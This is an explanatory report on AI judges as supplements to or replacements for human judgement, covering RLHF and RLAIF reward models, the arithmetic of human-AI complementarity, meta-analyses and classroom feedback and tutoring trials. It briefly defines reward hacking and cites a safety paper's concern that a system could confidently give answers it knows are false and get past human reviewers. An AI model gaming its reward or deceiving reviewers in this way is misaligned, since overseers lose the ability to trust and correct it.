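# AI Feedback Alongside Human Judgement or in Place of It, in Education and in AI Training

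## What it means to add an AI judge or to replace a human one

An AI judge is an AI system that scores, grades or compares pieces of work. Schools and exam boards use AI judges on students' writing, and AI developers use them on chatbots' answers. Both groups began with human judges and now have to decide how much of the judging people should still do. An AI judge can work alone, or it can work with people in several very different ways.

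In October, a teacher might comment on a student's essay about the causes of the First World War to help the student write a better one in November. An examiner who reads the essay in June would instead mark it to certify what the student can do, and that mark may decide a university place. Judgements of a chatbot's answers, such as its answer to someone who asks who the president of South Africa is, also have two uses. With many such judgements, a developer can train the model by shifting it towards the answers that judges liked, or measure it by counting how often its answers beat those of another model.

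A mistake has different consequences in each case. A student can ignore a bad comment. A wrong exam mark affects one student and stands unless somebody notices it. One wrong judgement in a training set of tens of thousands hardly matters, because random errors largely cancel out in the average, but a mistake that the judge makes every time matters a great deal, because the model learns it.

A grader is an AI judge that gives a mark, and a critic is one that points out flaws in a piece of work, usually for a human who then decides.

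### From a preference to a reward

Most human judgement enters a chatbot's training as a preference label, a record of which of two answers a judge considers better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that judges are asked to compare answers because people find this much easier than writing an ideal one. Its running example is a question about South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The human judge preferred the second answer, and the label records only that preference.

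The label then has to become a number. A reward model is a model that learns from preference labels to give any answer a numerical score, the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, sets out the standard method. If the preferred answer has score *a* and the other has score *b*, the reward model's probability that a judge prefers the first is

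P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

and training adjusts the scores so as to make −log P small. Suppose both answers start at 0. Then P is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If training moves the Ramaphosa answer to 1.5 and the Zuma answer to −0.5, the gap is 2, P rises to 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13. Only the gap counts: adding 10 to both scores would change nothing. After many thousands of such pairs the reward model can score answers that no human has seen.

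If the preferred answer was correct but also longer and more cautious, the label doesn't show which of these qualities made it preferred. A reward model can learn to separate them only from other pairs, such as pairs in which the shorter answer was correct.

In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward only approximates what people want. Reward hacking is when a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better.

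In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the judgements instead of a person. It receives the question, the two answers and instructions on how to judge them, then picks one answer. Its labels have the same form as human ones, so the rest of the procedure can stay the same, which makes substitution technically easy. For the same reason, nobody can tell from a finished reward model which of its tendencies came from people.

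### The designs

In replacement, the AI's judgement counts and no human judges the same case, though people may have written the marking criteria. For example, a student might paste a draft into ChatGPT and revise it from the comments, or a developer might let a language model label every pair in a training set.

A supplement is any design in which human and AI judgement both shape the result. The most familiar kind is assistance, in which a human decides after seeing the AI's output. *Pedagogical framework for hybrid intelligent feedback* (Banihashem, Noroozi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wan and Chen in which GPT-3.5 drafted comments on students' written tasks and instructors revised them. About 30% of the drafted statements needed significant changes. An AI critic is also a form of assistance. The danger of assistance is over-reliance, in which the human follows the AI when it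 is wrong and does worse than without it.

In routing, each case goes to either the AI or a human, often depending on how confident the AI is. An exam board might let the AI grade the 800 scripts in every 1,000 that it is most confident about and send the other 200 to examiners. If the AI confidently misgrades one of the 800, no examiner sees the mistake.

In second marking, a human examiner and an AI mark the same essay independently, and a rule combines their marks. The rule might average the marks, or call in another examiner when they differ by more than a grade. The first examiner does not see the AI's mark and so cannot rely on it, but the exam board saves little labour if a person still reads every essay.

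With mixed training labels, people provide some of the preference labels and an AI judge provides the others. Lambert gives the example of NVIDIA, which used human preference data from Scale AI, a labelling firm, together with feedback from language models for several of its Nemotron models. In this design, people influence the finished chatbot only through its training, and no person approves its later answers.

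The remaining design corrects an AI judge with a sample of human verdicts. Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 chatbot answers. People check a random 200 and pass 150, while the AI had passed 162 of the same 200. The AI's pass rate on the sample was 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 74%, subject to the sampling error of a small check. This corrects the average but does not show which of the other 9,800 verdicts were wrong, so the design is far better suited to measuring a model than to certifying a student.

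All the supplements just described have "a human in the loop", but the phrase doesn't specify how much a person reads or how their reading affects the marks. With 1,000 essays, a teacher under assistance handles all 1,000 but starts from the AI's draft. An examiner in second marking also reads all 1,000, but without a draft. In the routing example, people read 200. With a corrected judge, they might read 100, and their reading would not change any individual student's mark. Some would also apply the phrase to a person who wrote the criteria and read no essays, so a school that promises parents a human in the loop has not told them whether anyone will read their child's work.

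Understanding a design also requires knowing what it displaces, not just what it is called. ChatGPT's comments on a draft may replace a teacher's comments, or they may be the only comments on a draft that no teacher would have had time to read. The AI does the same thing in both cases, but the student's gain or loss is quite different. Banihashem and colleagues mostly have the second situation in mind when they say that AI can be an independent source of feedback without replacing teachers.

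They also define hybrid intelligence as human-AI collaboration that achieves what neither could alone. This result is usually called complementarity, meaning that the combination does better than either the human or the AI alone. Complementarity is different from being a supplement, which is evident from a design's workflow. It has to be measured, because a teacher who edits an AI's comments could in principle make them worse.

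### From the box of papers to the written constitution

Ellis Page taught high-school English in the early 1950s. He told Education Week (1995) that he noticed he had a box of essays to mark at weekends, unlike the mathematics teachers. His *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) says that his remedy, Project Essay Grade, began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Lamoreaux's *Robo-Grader* describes a trial using 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, each judged by at least four teachers. The project then looked for features of the text that might account for the teachers' judgements.

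The earliest essay-scoring machine rested on at least 1,088 human judgements. It was meant to reduce teachers' marking, but it relied on teachers to define a good essay. By 1995 Page had tested a newer version for three years, and Education Week reported that it scored essays more reliably than a handful of human judges. Reliability here means consistency, which is useful in a marker but limited, because a program that graded by word count alone would be perfectly consistent.

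Learning from human preferences has a different history in AI training. Before 2017, researchers had people score a software agent's actions one at a time. That year, Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari video games and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the choices and used it to train the agent. From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, first on narrow tasks such as summarising. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, with a reward model trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and later that year trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

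Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, introduced the term RLAIF. Its developers wrote a list of principles, the constitution, covering questions such as whether an answer encourages violence. As Lambert describes it, the model first criticised and revised its own answers against these principles and trained on the revisions. Next, a language model read pairs of answers alongside a principle and chose the better of each pair. In early versions, the developers offered the options "A" and "B" and checked which letter the model gave the higher probability.

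Anthropic did not hand all the judging to the AI, though. Human labels still taught the model to be helpful, and AI labels taught it to be harmless. The work that gave RLAIF its name was therefore, taken as a whole, a case of mixed training labels, with the labour divided by criterion. Banihashem and colleagues suggest a similar division for essays, where the teacher takes the content and argument and the AI takes the grammar and style. (How well Constitutional AI worked belongs with the other experiments on AI preferences.)

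AI judges are now common in AI development. Lambert calls RLAIF a default method for the later stages of training, with too many examples to list easily. He thinks AI judges are even more prominent in evaluation, since many more people test models than train them. But he says AI labels have not replaced human ones, and companies across the industry regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expect to bring in people as they grow. Lambert writes from experience as a practitioner and gives no count. The developers of the leading models do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders do not know what share of the labels comes from people.

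The evidence from schools is less precise. Banihashem and colleagues report that generative AI tools are spreading rapidly in higher education, where teachers use them for lesson plans, quizzes and summaries of student responses, and students use them for drafting and tutoring. They say AI feedback is expanding quickly across many kinds of task, but they give no figures. General figures for AI use in schools would overstate the use of AI judges, because they would include uses that involve no judging, such as a teacher writing a quiz with ChatGPT.

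### Why use an AI judge, and why keep a human one

The most obvious reason to use an AI judge is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. For 100,000 labels, the total is about $100,000 or more with human judges and less than $1,000 with AI, a difference that decides whether a university group can run the experiment. Teachers are shorter of time than of money. Banihashem and colleagues point to growing classes and workloads, and to the value of giving students comments while they still have the task in mind.

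Human and AI judges also differ in consistency. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Suppose an essay deserves 60. Four teachers might give it 52, 57, 64 and 67, which average to 60, while an AI grader might give it 66 every time. The AI grader would suit someone who wants identical essays to get identical marks, but if several teachers can mark each essay, their average would be closer to the deserved mark. This is only a rule of thumb, and Lambert also cites work in which language models were inconsistent judges and other work in which they favoured their own answers over those of other models.

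AI developers have a further reason to use AI judges, because an annotator may know less than the model, while a teacher normally knows more than the student. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI systems at human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and supervisor widens. They worry, for example, that a system could confidently give answers it knows are false and that human reviewers would fail to catch them. They therefore plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems rather than rely purely on people. This is a planning assumption about future systems, and it does not by itself show that an AI judge would assess a particular answer better than a person today.

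One argument for keeping human judges is that their labels are direct evidence of what people want, which matters if the purpose of RLHF is to fit a chatbot to those wants. AI labels are evidence of what another model has learned about them. Lambert expects that AI feedback will never fully replace human data. He mentions the idea that human data gives developers finer control over how a product behaves, but adds that nobody has studied this.

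In education the argument is more often about the relationship between teacher and student. Banihashem and colleagues credit human judges with empathy and a grasp of context. A teacher may know, for example, that a student has just changed schools or didn't read last month's comments on structure. Trust matters too, because a student who doubts the source of a comment is less likely to act on it. But a human source does not guarantee trust, and Banihashem and colleagues also note that students often doubt the competence of the classmates who review their work.

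Accountability is hardest for a machine to provide. A student who disputes a grade wants someone who can explain it and has the authority to change it, and signing an AI grade without reading it does not provide that. Banihashem and colleagues propose research into systems that would explain their feedback and let students ask follow-up questions. They also caution that feedback from a complicated mix of teacher and AI could arrive later and be less personal than the teacher's own comments, so adding people may not always be the safe choice.

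## How to test whether a human and an AI together beat either alone

Suppose a school has some teachers mark a set of essays unaided and others mark the same essays with an AI grader's verdicts in view, and the aided teachers make fewer mistakes. This trial has two arms, or conditions being compared. Its result is a good reason to give teachers the grader rather than have them mark unaided, but it doesn't justify keeping the teachers, because the trial didn't measure how the grader would do alone. The grader might have made fewer mistakes alone than the aided teachers.

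Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that many experiments found a benefit from AI advice mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. People in such an experiment could improve by accepting every suggestion unread. A fair test therefore needs to compare people alone, the AI alone, and people with AI advice on the same cases. Two arms are enough only when either people alone or the AI alone is not an option in practice. For example, if the law requires a person to decide every exam grade, the test only needs to compare people with and without AI advice.

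### A hundred essays

Suppose a teacher and an AI grader separately judge whether each of 100 essays should pass or fail. Someone who knows the correct verdicts then sorts the results into four cells.

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 45 | 25 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 20 |

Of 100 essays, the AI judges 70 correctly and the teacher 55. They agree on 65 essays. Both are right on 45 of these and wrong on 20, and choosing between their verdicts can't change those results. They disagree on the other 35, and since there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of them is right each time. Someone who always knew which one to follow would score 45 + 35 = 80, the result of perfect routing.

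Real combinations fall short of that. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the combination follows whoever is right, then its score is

45 + 35*q*.

To beat the teacher, *q* has to exceed 10/35, or 29%. To beat the AI, it has to exceed 25/35, or 71%. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 62.5, halfway between the two solo scores. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, a preprint by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), derives the same midpoint for any two judges when a coin toss settles their disagreements. A combination that follows the right judge in only 40% of disagreements scores 59, which is worse than the coin. It would still count as a success in a two-arm trial against the teacher alone, who scores 55.

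The formula also gives the two conditions for complementarity. One is that the errors must not coincide. If the AI still scores 70 and the teacher 55, but the teacher is right only on essays that the AI also gets right, then both are right on 55 essays, only the AI on 15, and neither on 30. Perfect routing then scores 70, no better than the AI alone. If the errors were statistically independent instead, an equally accurate teacher would be right on an average of 16.5 essays that the AI gets wrong, and perfect routing would score 86.5.

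The other condition is a signal of who is right. In the original table, the teacher could correct the AI on 10 essays. But suppose she and the AI each sound as sure when they are wrong as when they are right, and nothing about the essays indicates who is right. Then the best policy is to follow the AI every time, which scores 70 and leaves those 10 essays wrong.

When the AI assists the teacher, the same arithmetic applies to the times she overrides it. If she rightly overrides the AI on 8 of the 10 essays and wrongly on 5 of the 25, the combination scores 73. If she catches the same 8 but wrongly overrides it on 12, the combination scores 66. A school that counted only the AI mistakes its teachers caught would miss this difference. The 3-essay lead over the AI alone in the first case could also easily be luck, because it comes from only 13 overrides, 8 right and 5 wrong. A serious test needs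 many more essays.

Researchers can fill in the four cells before they try any combination, because the cells need only the results of the human and the AI working alone. The ceiling they give applies when the final answer must be one of the two original answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes this kind of choice from an exchange that can end in an answer neither party gave at first. For example, a teacher who would have given an essay 52 might read the AI's reasons for 66 and settle on 60. Discussion could therefore recover some of the 20 essays that both judges got wrong, though it could equally lead a teacher to abandon the right mark on some of the 45.

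### Knowing whose verdict to follow

The best evidence that people and machines make mistakes on different cases comes from image recognition. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five neural networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. They then estimated the correlation between any two judges' underlying scores, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people or two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

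Differences of this kind can still be too small to be worth much. In the experiments reported in *Who Should I Trust* (2023), people with AI advice beat both people alone and the AI alone, but only by about 3–4%. One of the main reasons was that there were few cases that just one of the two could get right, which are the cases in the table's off-diagonal cells. Changing how much people trusted the AI could not have added more of them.

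The usual signal is confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a task where language models were better than people. Neuroscientists read two versions of a research abstract, one real and one with altered results, then picked the real one and said how sure they were. Each of the 171 experts judged three of the 100 test cases. Three versions of Llama 2, a 2023 language model, did the same task. Each model picked the abstract to which it gave the higher probability, and the gap between the two probabilities served as its confidence.

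The researchers never let the experts and the models talk. They combined the verdicts afterwards with a formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M)),

where P is the probability that the first version is the real one. For the human, x_H is positive if she chose the first version and negative if she chose the second, and its size is her confidence. The term x_M does the same for the model. The weights β come from cases with known answers, and Yáñez and colleagues always fitted them without the test case that they were about to predict. To see how it works, set β₀ to 0, the human's weight to 1 and the model's to 2. An expert chooses the first version with confidence 0.9, and the model chooses the second with 0.2. The sum is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, P is 0.62 and the expert prevails, despite her lower weight. If the model's confidence had been 0.8, the sum would be −0.7, P would be 0.33 and the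 model would prevail.

Adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models, although the humans were less accurate than the models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings and kept only the choices, teams with a human were no longer reliably better than teams without one. This is almost inevitable for a pair, because with two options and fixed weights the formula picks the more heavily weighted judge's answer in practically every disagreement, so it can't beat that judge by much. The experiment was also fairly favourable to human-machine teams. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately passed over the strongest models and used the test cases on which the gap between models and experts was smaller, because a person can add little to a vastly better partner. They acknowledge that the benefit could shrink as models improve.

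The evidence on confidence is less consistent for images. Steyvers and colleagues found that, with the most heavily distorted photographs, adding the human's confidence raised the accuracy of human-network pairs from 63.6% to 68.6%, and adding the network's instead raised it to 70.7%. But Yáñez and colleagues reanalysed photographs from the same collection with their own formula and found that human-machine teams did as well without confidence ratings. The value of confidence appears to depend on the task and on how the judgements are combined.

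Good confidence ratings don't guarantee that combining judges will improve accuracy. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no does worse than the least accurate judge in some situations, unless the rule practically always follows the same judge. This applies to averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident judge.

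A judge's confidence can be well calibrated over all its cases but not on the cases where the other judge disagrees. Suppose an AI is 90% confident about each of 100 essays and is right about 90 of them. A teacher disagrees with it on 15 essays, which include all 10 of the AI's mistakes. The AI is therefore right on only 5 of the 15 disputed essays, despite its 90% confidence. If the teacher is 67% sure on each of those essays, a rule that follows the more confident judge would side with the AI every time and get 10 wrong, while siding with the teacher would get only 5 wrong.

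Peng and colleagues name two ways out. If the judges' errors are independent, combining them is safe in the way that a jury's majority vote is, but nobody can count on that with a human and an AI. The alternative is to collect cases that both have judged and whose answers somebody knows, and to learn from these whom to follow when. Yáñez and colleagues did exactly this when they fitted their weights. There is one exception that needs no such data. A judge who is fully certain, and calibrated, can always overrule the other, so one party could decide everything while the other steps in only for obvious mistakes. (The fact-checking and multi-task experiments on sending uncertain cases to people have a section of their own.)

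### What happened in several hundred experiments

Combining results across studies requires a common scale. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, so that accuracy scores and quality ratings can be averaged together. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and included only experiments that reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together.

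The combinations did clearly better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The same experiments would therefore have favoured the combinations if the AI had not also been tested alone. The negative average applies to the designs that researchers happened to test. In more than 95% of them, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. The results also varied enormously, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular school or laboratory.

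The results varied partly with the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, *g* was 0.19. This figure rests on only 34 results and could well be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. By this definition, grading an essay or choosing the better of two chatbot answers is a decision task, while writing comments for a student is a creation task. A teacher might therefore gain from an AI when writing comments but not when grading, though the study did not test marking specifically.

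Whether the humans or the AI did better alone was a stronger predictor. The combination beat both when the humans were better (effect size 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Without a test of the AI alone, the hotel experiment would have looked like the bigger success, because adding the AI raised people's scores by 14 points there and by 9 in the bird experiment.

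Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. A person who keeps her own verdict unless something changes her mind starts from the score humans get alone. When humans outperform the AI, that is already the score to beat, so each piece of advice she is right to accept puts her ahead. When the AI is better, she first has to make up the difference between the two scores.

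The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most of them used AI that classified or predicted rather than chatbots. The same researchers have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for, read and code the papers. By October 2026 the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers. The combinations again did better than humans alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35), though the second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included an AI-alone condition, so most of them can't show whether a combination beats both humans and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated step. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the newest models are probably underrepresented.

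Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the original 74 papers and raised a different objection, that people in the typical study had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. They worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without ever learning the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each case. In those conditions *g* was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without such feedback, but neither was clearly different from zero.

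The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its output, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need the correct answers to learn to tell good advice from bad. That reading goes a little beyond the data, since the 0.30 comes from only 24 results and none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally. Still, it is a reason not to use a single session with people new to an AI grader to predict how a teacher would work with it after a year. The teacher would need a way to find out the correct marks, which ordinary marking doesn't supply.

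### Choices that can reverse the verdict

Besides using the same cases, a fair comparison can match the number of judges. A human-AI pair has two judges, so some of its advantage over a single human might come from having any second opinion. Steyvers and colleagues therefore compared human-network pairs with pairs of humans and pairs of networks. The mixed pairs did better than both only when the human and the network had roughly similar accuracy. Within that range, a less accurate partner of the other kind helped more than a second partner of the same kind.

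The comparison changes again when each option gets the same budget. At Lambert's estimated label prices, adding the AI to a human raises the cost of a label by less than 1%, while adding a human to the AI multiplies it by more than a hundred. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't tell from an accuracy test on the same 1,000 pairs which kind of label would train the better chatbot.

Teachers are short of time. Suppose a teacher marks an essay in 10 minutes alone and in 6 with an AI draft, equally well. Comparing accuracy on the same number of essays would show no benefit from the AI, but in five hours she can mark 50 essays instead of 30. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to report time and cost alongside accuracy. They also ask them to weigh errors by their consequences. A human who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if she prevents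 the rare mistake that would deny a student a university place.

The test also needs a source of correct answers. In the neuroscience task they came from the published abstract, and for the photographs they came from labels in an established database. Essays have no such labels, so somebody has to decide what each one deserves, usually another human marker or a panel, and those decisions can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the teacher and the AI disagreed on 35 essays, and the AI was right on 25 of them. If the panel that sets the correct verdicts shares the teacher's bias towards long essays and sides with her on 15 of those 25, the AI is right on only 10 of the disputed essays and the teacher on 25. The AI's score falls from 70 to 55 and the teacher's rises from 55 to 70, though neither has changed any verdicts. An answer key written by a similar AI would favour the AI instead.

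Finally, accuracy may not be the outcome anyone wants. A correct comment on a draft can teach the student nothing, for instance because it supplies the finished sentence. Vaccaro and colleagues caution in *AutoAnalysis* that their averages don't establish any effect on whether people learn or keep their skills. A trial of feedback has to assess what students write later, preferably without help.

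In AI training, the outcome is the finished model, and labels from a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. Suppose one judge mislabels 30% of pairs at random, while another mislabels only 20% but always by preferring the longer answer. A reward model trained on the second judge's labels would learn to reward length, while the first judge's random mistakes would largely cancel out.

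## Feedback to students from teachers, from AI and from both

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025. The course's 354 students were assigned two essays. For each, they submitted a draft, received comments from a teaching assistant, and submitted a revised version for a grade. The assistant commented unaided on one essay and could see and use an AI critic's suggestions on the other. The trial covered 11 assistants and 1,366 essays, counting drafts and final versions separately. Most earlier research had asked experts or software to rate the quality of AI comments, while this trial also looked at what students did with them.

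### How FeedbackWriter drafts a comment

The system, FeedbackWriter, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. It works through a rubric, a list of points the essay should contain. One assignment asked students to analyse a policy, such as a tax on water for farming, at a time when consumers are switching to oat milk. One rubric item required them to identify almond milk and oat milk as substitutes in consumption. A student who discussed only the market for oat milk would not meet that requirement.

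FeedbackWriter first highlights the sentences in which the student tries to address the item. Next it checks whether the essay satisfies the item, with instructions to answer "yes" only if every required element is present and correct. It then drafts a comment, either praise if the essay satisfies the item or a hint if it doesn't. For this mistake, the hint was a question about how almond milk relates to the alternatives in consumers' choices and how that might affect the market.

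The assistant sees the draft beside a stock comment that instructors supplied for the same item in earlier semesters. The box for the comment to the student starts empty, which Lu and colleagues chose to discourage over-reliance. The assistant fills it by inserting the draft or the stock comment, or by writing a new one, and can edit the text. The assistant can also reverse the AI's judgement of the item, which changes a hint to praise or praise to a hint.

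The accuracy of the AI's judgements depends on how clear the rubric is. In an earlier study of the same course, *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025), five assistants compared AI comments with their own over 20 one-hour sessions. The AI often confused "demand" with "quantity demanded" when the rubric didn't define the terms. It also marked students wrong for expressing the right idea in other words, such as "the demand curve shifts left" instead of "demand decreases". Before the trial, the researchers and instructors rewrote many rubric items to spell out definitions and acceptable alternatives. Assistants still reversed an average of 4.7 AI judgements per first draft on the first assignment, but only 0.7 on the second, which had a clearer rubric.

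### Better revisions but no better quiz scores

Each assistant taught one section of the course. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned each assistant to begin with or without the AI, then swapped them for the second assignment. Because every assistant worked in both conditions, a few unusually good or strict assistants are unlikely to have produced the result. The screen layout, rubric and stock comments were the same with and without the AI.

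The average score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final draft with AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for the first draft, the assignment, the student and the assistant, Lu and colleagues estimated an advantage of 5 percentage points on the final draft with AI suggestions, or about two more rubric items. The effect size was half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.50), which would be enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile.

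Final drafts also scored about half a point higher for each additional AI comment on mistakes that assistants had inserted. This evidence is weaker because the assistants chose how many comments to insert, and they may have inserted more when the gaps in an essay were easy to fix.

GPT-4o produced all these scores, using the same rubric-based steps that had produced the suggestions. Lu and colleagues preferred them to the assistants' marks because the assistants' scoring varied widely and having one person re-mark every essay was impractical. They had an expert judge 60 essays item by item, and the AI matched 84.6% of the expert's 2,100 verdicts. They add that a model's known preference for its own prose should matter little here because students wrote the essays.

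Another bias, which could matter more, comes from using the same AI to suggest hints and score drafts. Suppose a student writes that the demand curve shifts left, the AI fails to recognise this as a decrease in demand, and the assistant passes on its hint. The student rewrites the sentence in the rubric's words, and the AI now counts the item as satisfied. The score goes up although the economics was already right. A student whose assistant worked unaided would probably not have received that hint. The 84.6% agreement can't rule out this bias, because the errors could still favour one condition. Blind human marking of the final drafts would show whether they did.

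Assistants sent students an average of 286 words of feedback per essay with the AI tool, FeedbackWriter, and 157 without it, though they spent about as long on each essay either way. Some of the gain may therefore come from the number of comments rather than their quality.

Lu and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the quality of individual comments. It rated 89% of the comments written with AI help as actionable, compared with 76% of those written without it, and 93% as leaving the student something to work out, compared with 82%. But the researchers had instructed FeedbackWriter to write specific comments that don't reveal the answer, so these ratings mostly show that it followed its instructions.

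The day after the final drafts were due, students could take a quiz on the same material for extra credit. The graders didn't know which students had received AI-assisted comments. Scores did not differ significantly between the conditions (*p* = 0.31). The raw averages were 59% with the AI and 56% without, but more of the results without the AI came from the second quiz, which was much harder.

The statistical model for the quiz held the quality of the final draft constant. This is an odd choice, since a better revision is the most obvious way for better comments to produce more learning. It probably made little difference, though, because a final draft that was 5 points better went with a quiz score less than half a point higher. Lu and colleagues suggest that the students had too little practice, since revising an essay gives a student about one chance to work on each idea. (Why better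 work may not mean more learning comes up again in the comparison between students and models.)

It is also unclear how much the assistants contributed. They kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements, reversed the other 11.3%, and edited 806 comments after inserting them. When a student had written "substitutes" where the rubric wanted "substitutes in consumption", one assistant kept the AI's comment and added a question about what kind of substitutes. When a student had missed a whole concept, assistants sometimes replaced several detailed AI comments with one about the concept. These changes look like improvements, but the trial can't show whether the assistants' choices and changes led to better essays, because assistants chose the comments in both conditions and no group got its feedback from the AI alone.

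Michigan Engineering's article on the trial, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, therefore goes beyond the evidence in the second half of its title. Lu and colleagues are more careful. They expect that assistants would improve on AI comments alone, but acknowledge that, because their system saved no time, AI-only feedback becomes more appealing to anyone who mainly wants to save time.

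### Helping a tutor during a lesson

A tutor in a live chat has much less time to think than someone marking essays. Two randomised trials tested AI help for mathematics tutors in this position. In one, the AI offered suggestions when the tutor asked. In the other, it drafted every message, and the tutor decided what to send.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 783 tutors at FEV Tutor, an American company. The tutors worked with 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6, all below grade level in mathematics and two-thirds economically disadvantaged. For seven weeks in spring 2024, about half the tutors, chosen at random, had a button that produced three possible replies to a pupil's mistake. They could edit a reply, ask for new ones, choose another teaching strategy or ignore the tool.

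The main outcome was the exit ticket, a short test that pupils had to pass before they could move on to the next lesson. They passed it in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the button and in 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't. Tutors used the button sparingly, clicking it a little over 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points in the sessions where tutors did so. That estimate assumes that having the button makes no difference unless the tutor presses it. The tutors with the button also received extra training in how to use it, though Wang and colleagues think this had little effect by itself.

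The tutors whom the company had rated lowest gained the most. Their pupils' pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it, so with the tool these tutors matched or exceeded higher-rated tutors who didn't have it. The tool had much less effect for tutors who were already good. This fits the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI combinations usually beat humans alone. No pupils worked with the AI alone, so it is unclear whether the weaker tutors contributed much beyond its suggestions.

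Wang and colleagues had originally planned to use end-of-year mathematics scores as their main outcome, and they found no significant gain in them. The trial wasn't well suited to finding one, because the platform kept matching pupils with different tutors. Most pupils therefore had some sessions with the button and some without, and what they learned in both kinds of session contributed to the same test score.

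*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the second trial, which ran in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. The 165 students were aged 13 to 15 and already used the mathematics platform of Eedi, an education company. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then repeated the question. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to pre-written hints and the other 74 to chats with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat either to one of 17 experienced teachers working alone or to LearnLM, a Google tutoring model, with one of the same teachers checking every message. Students couldn't see which kind of chat they were in.

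| Correct answers | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM and tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

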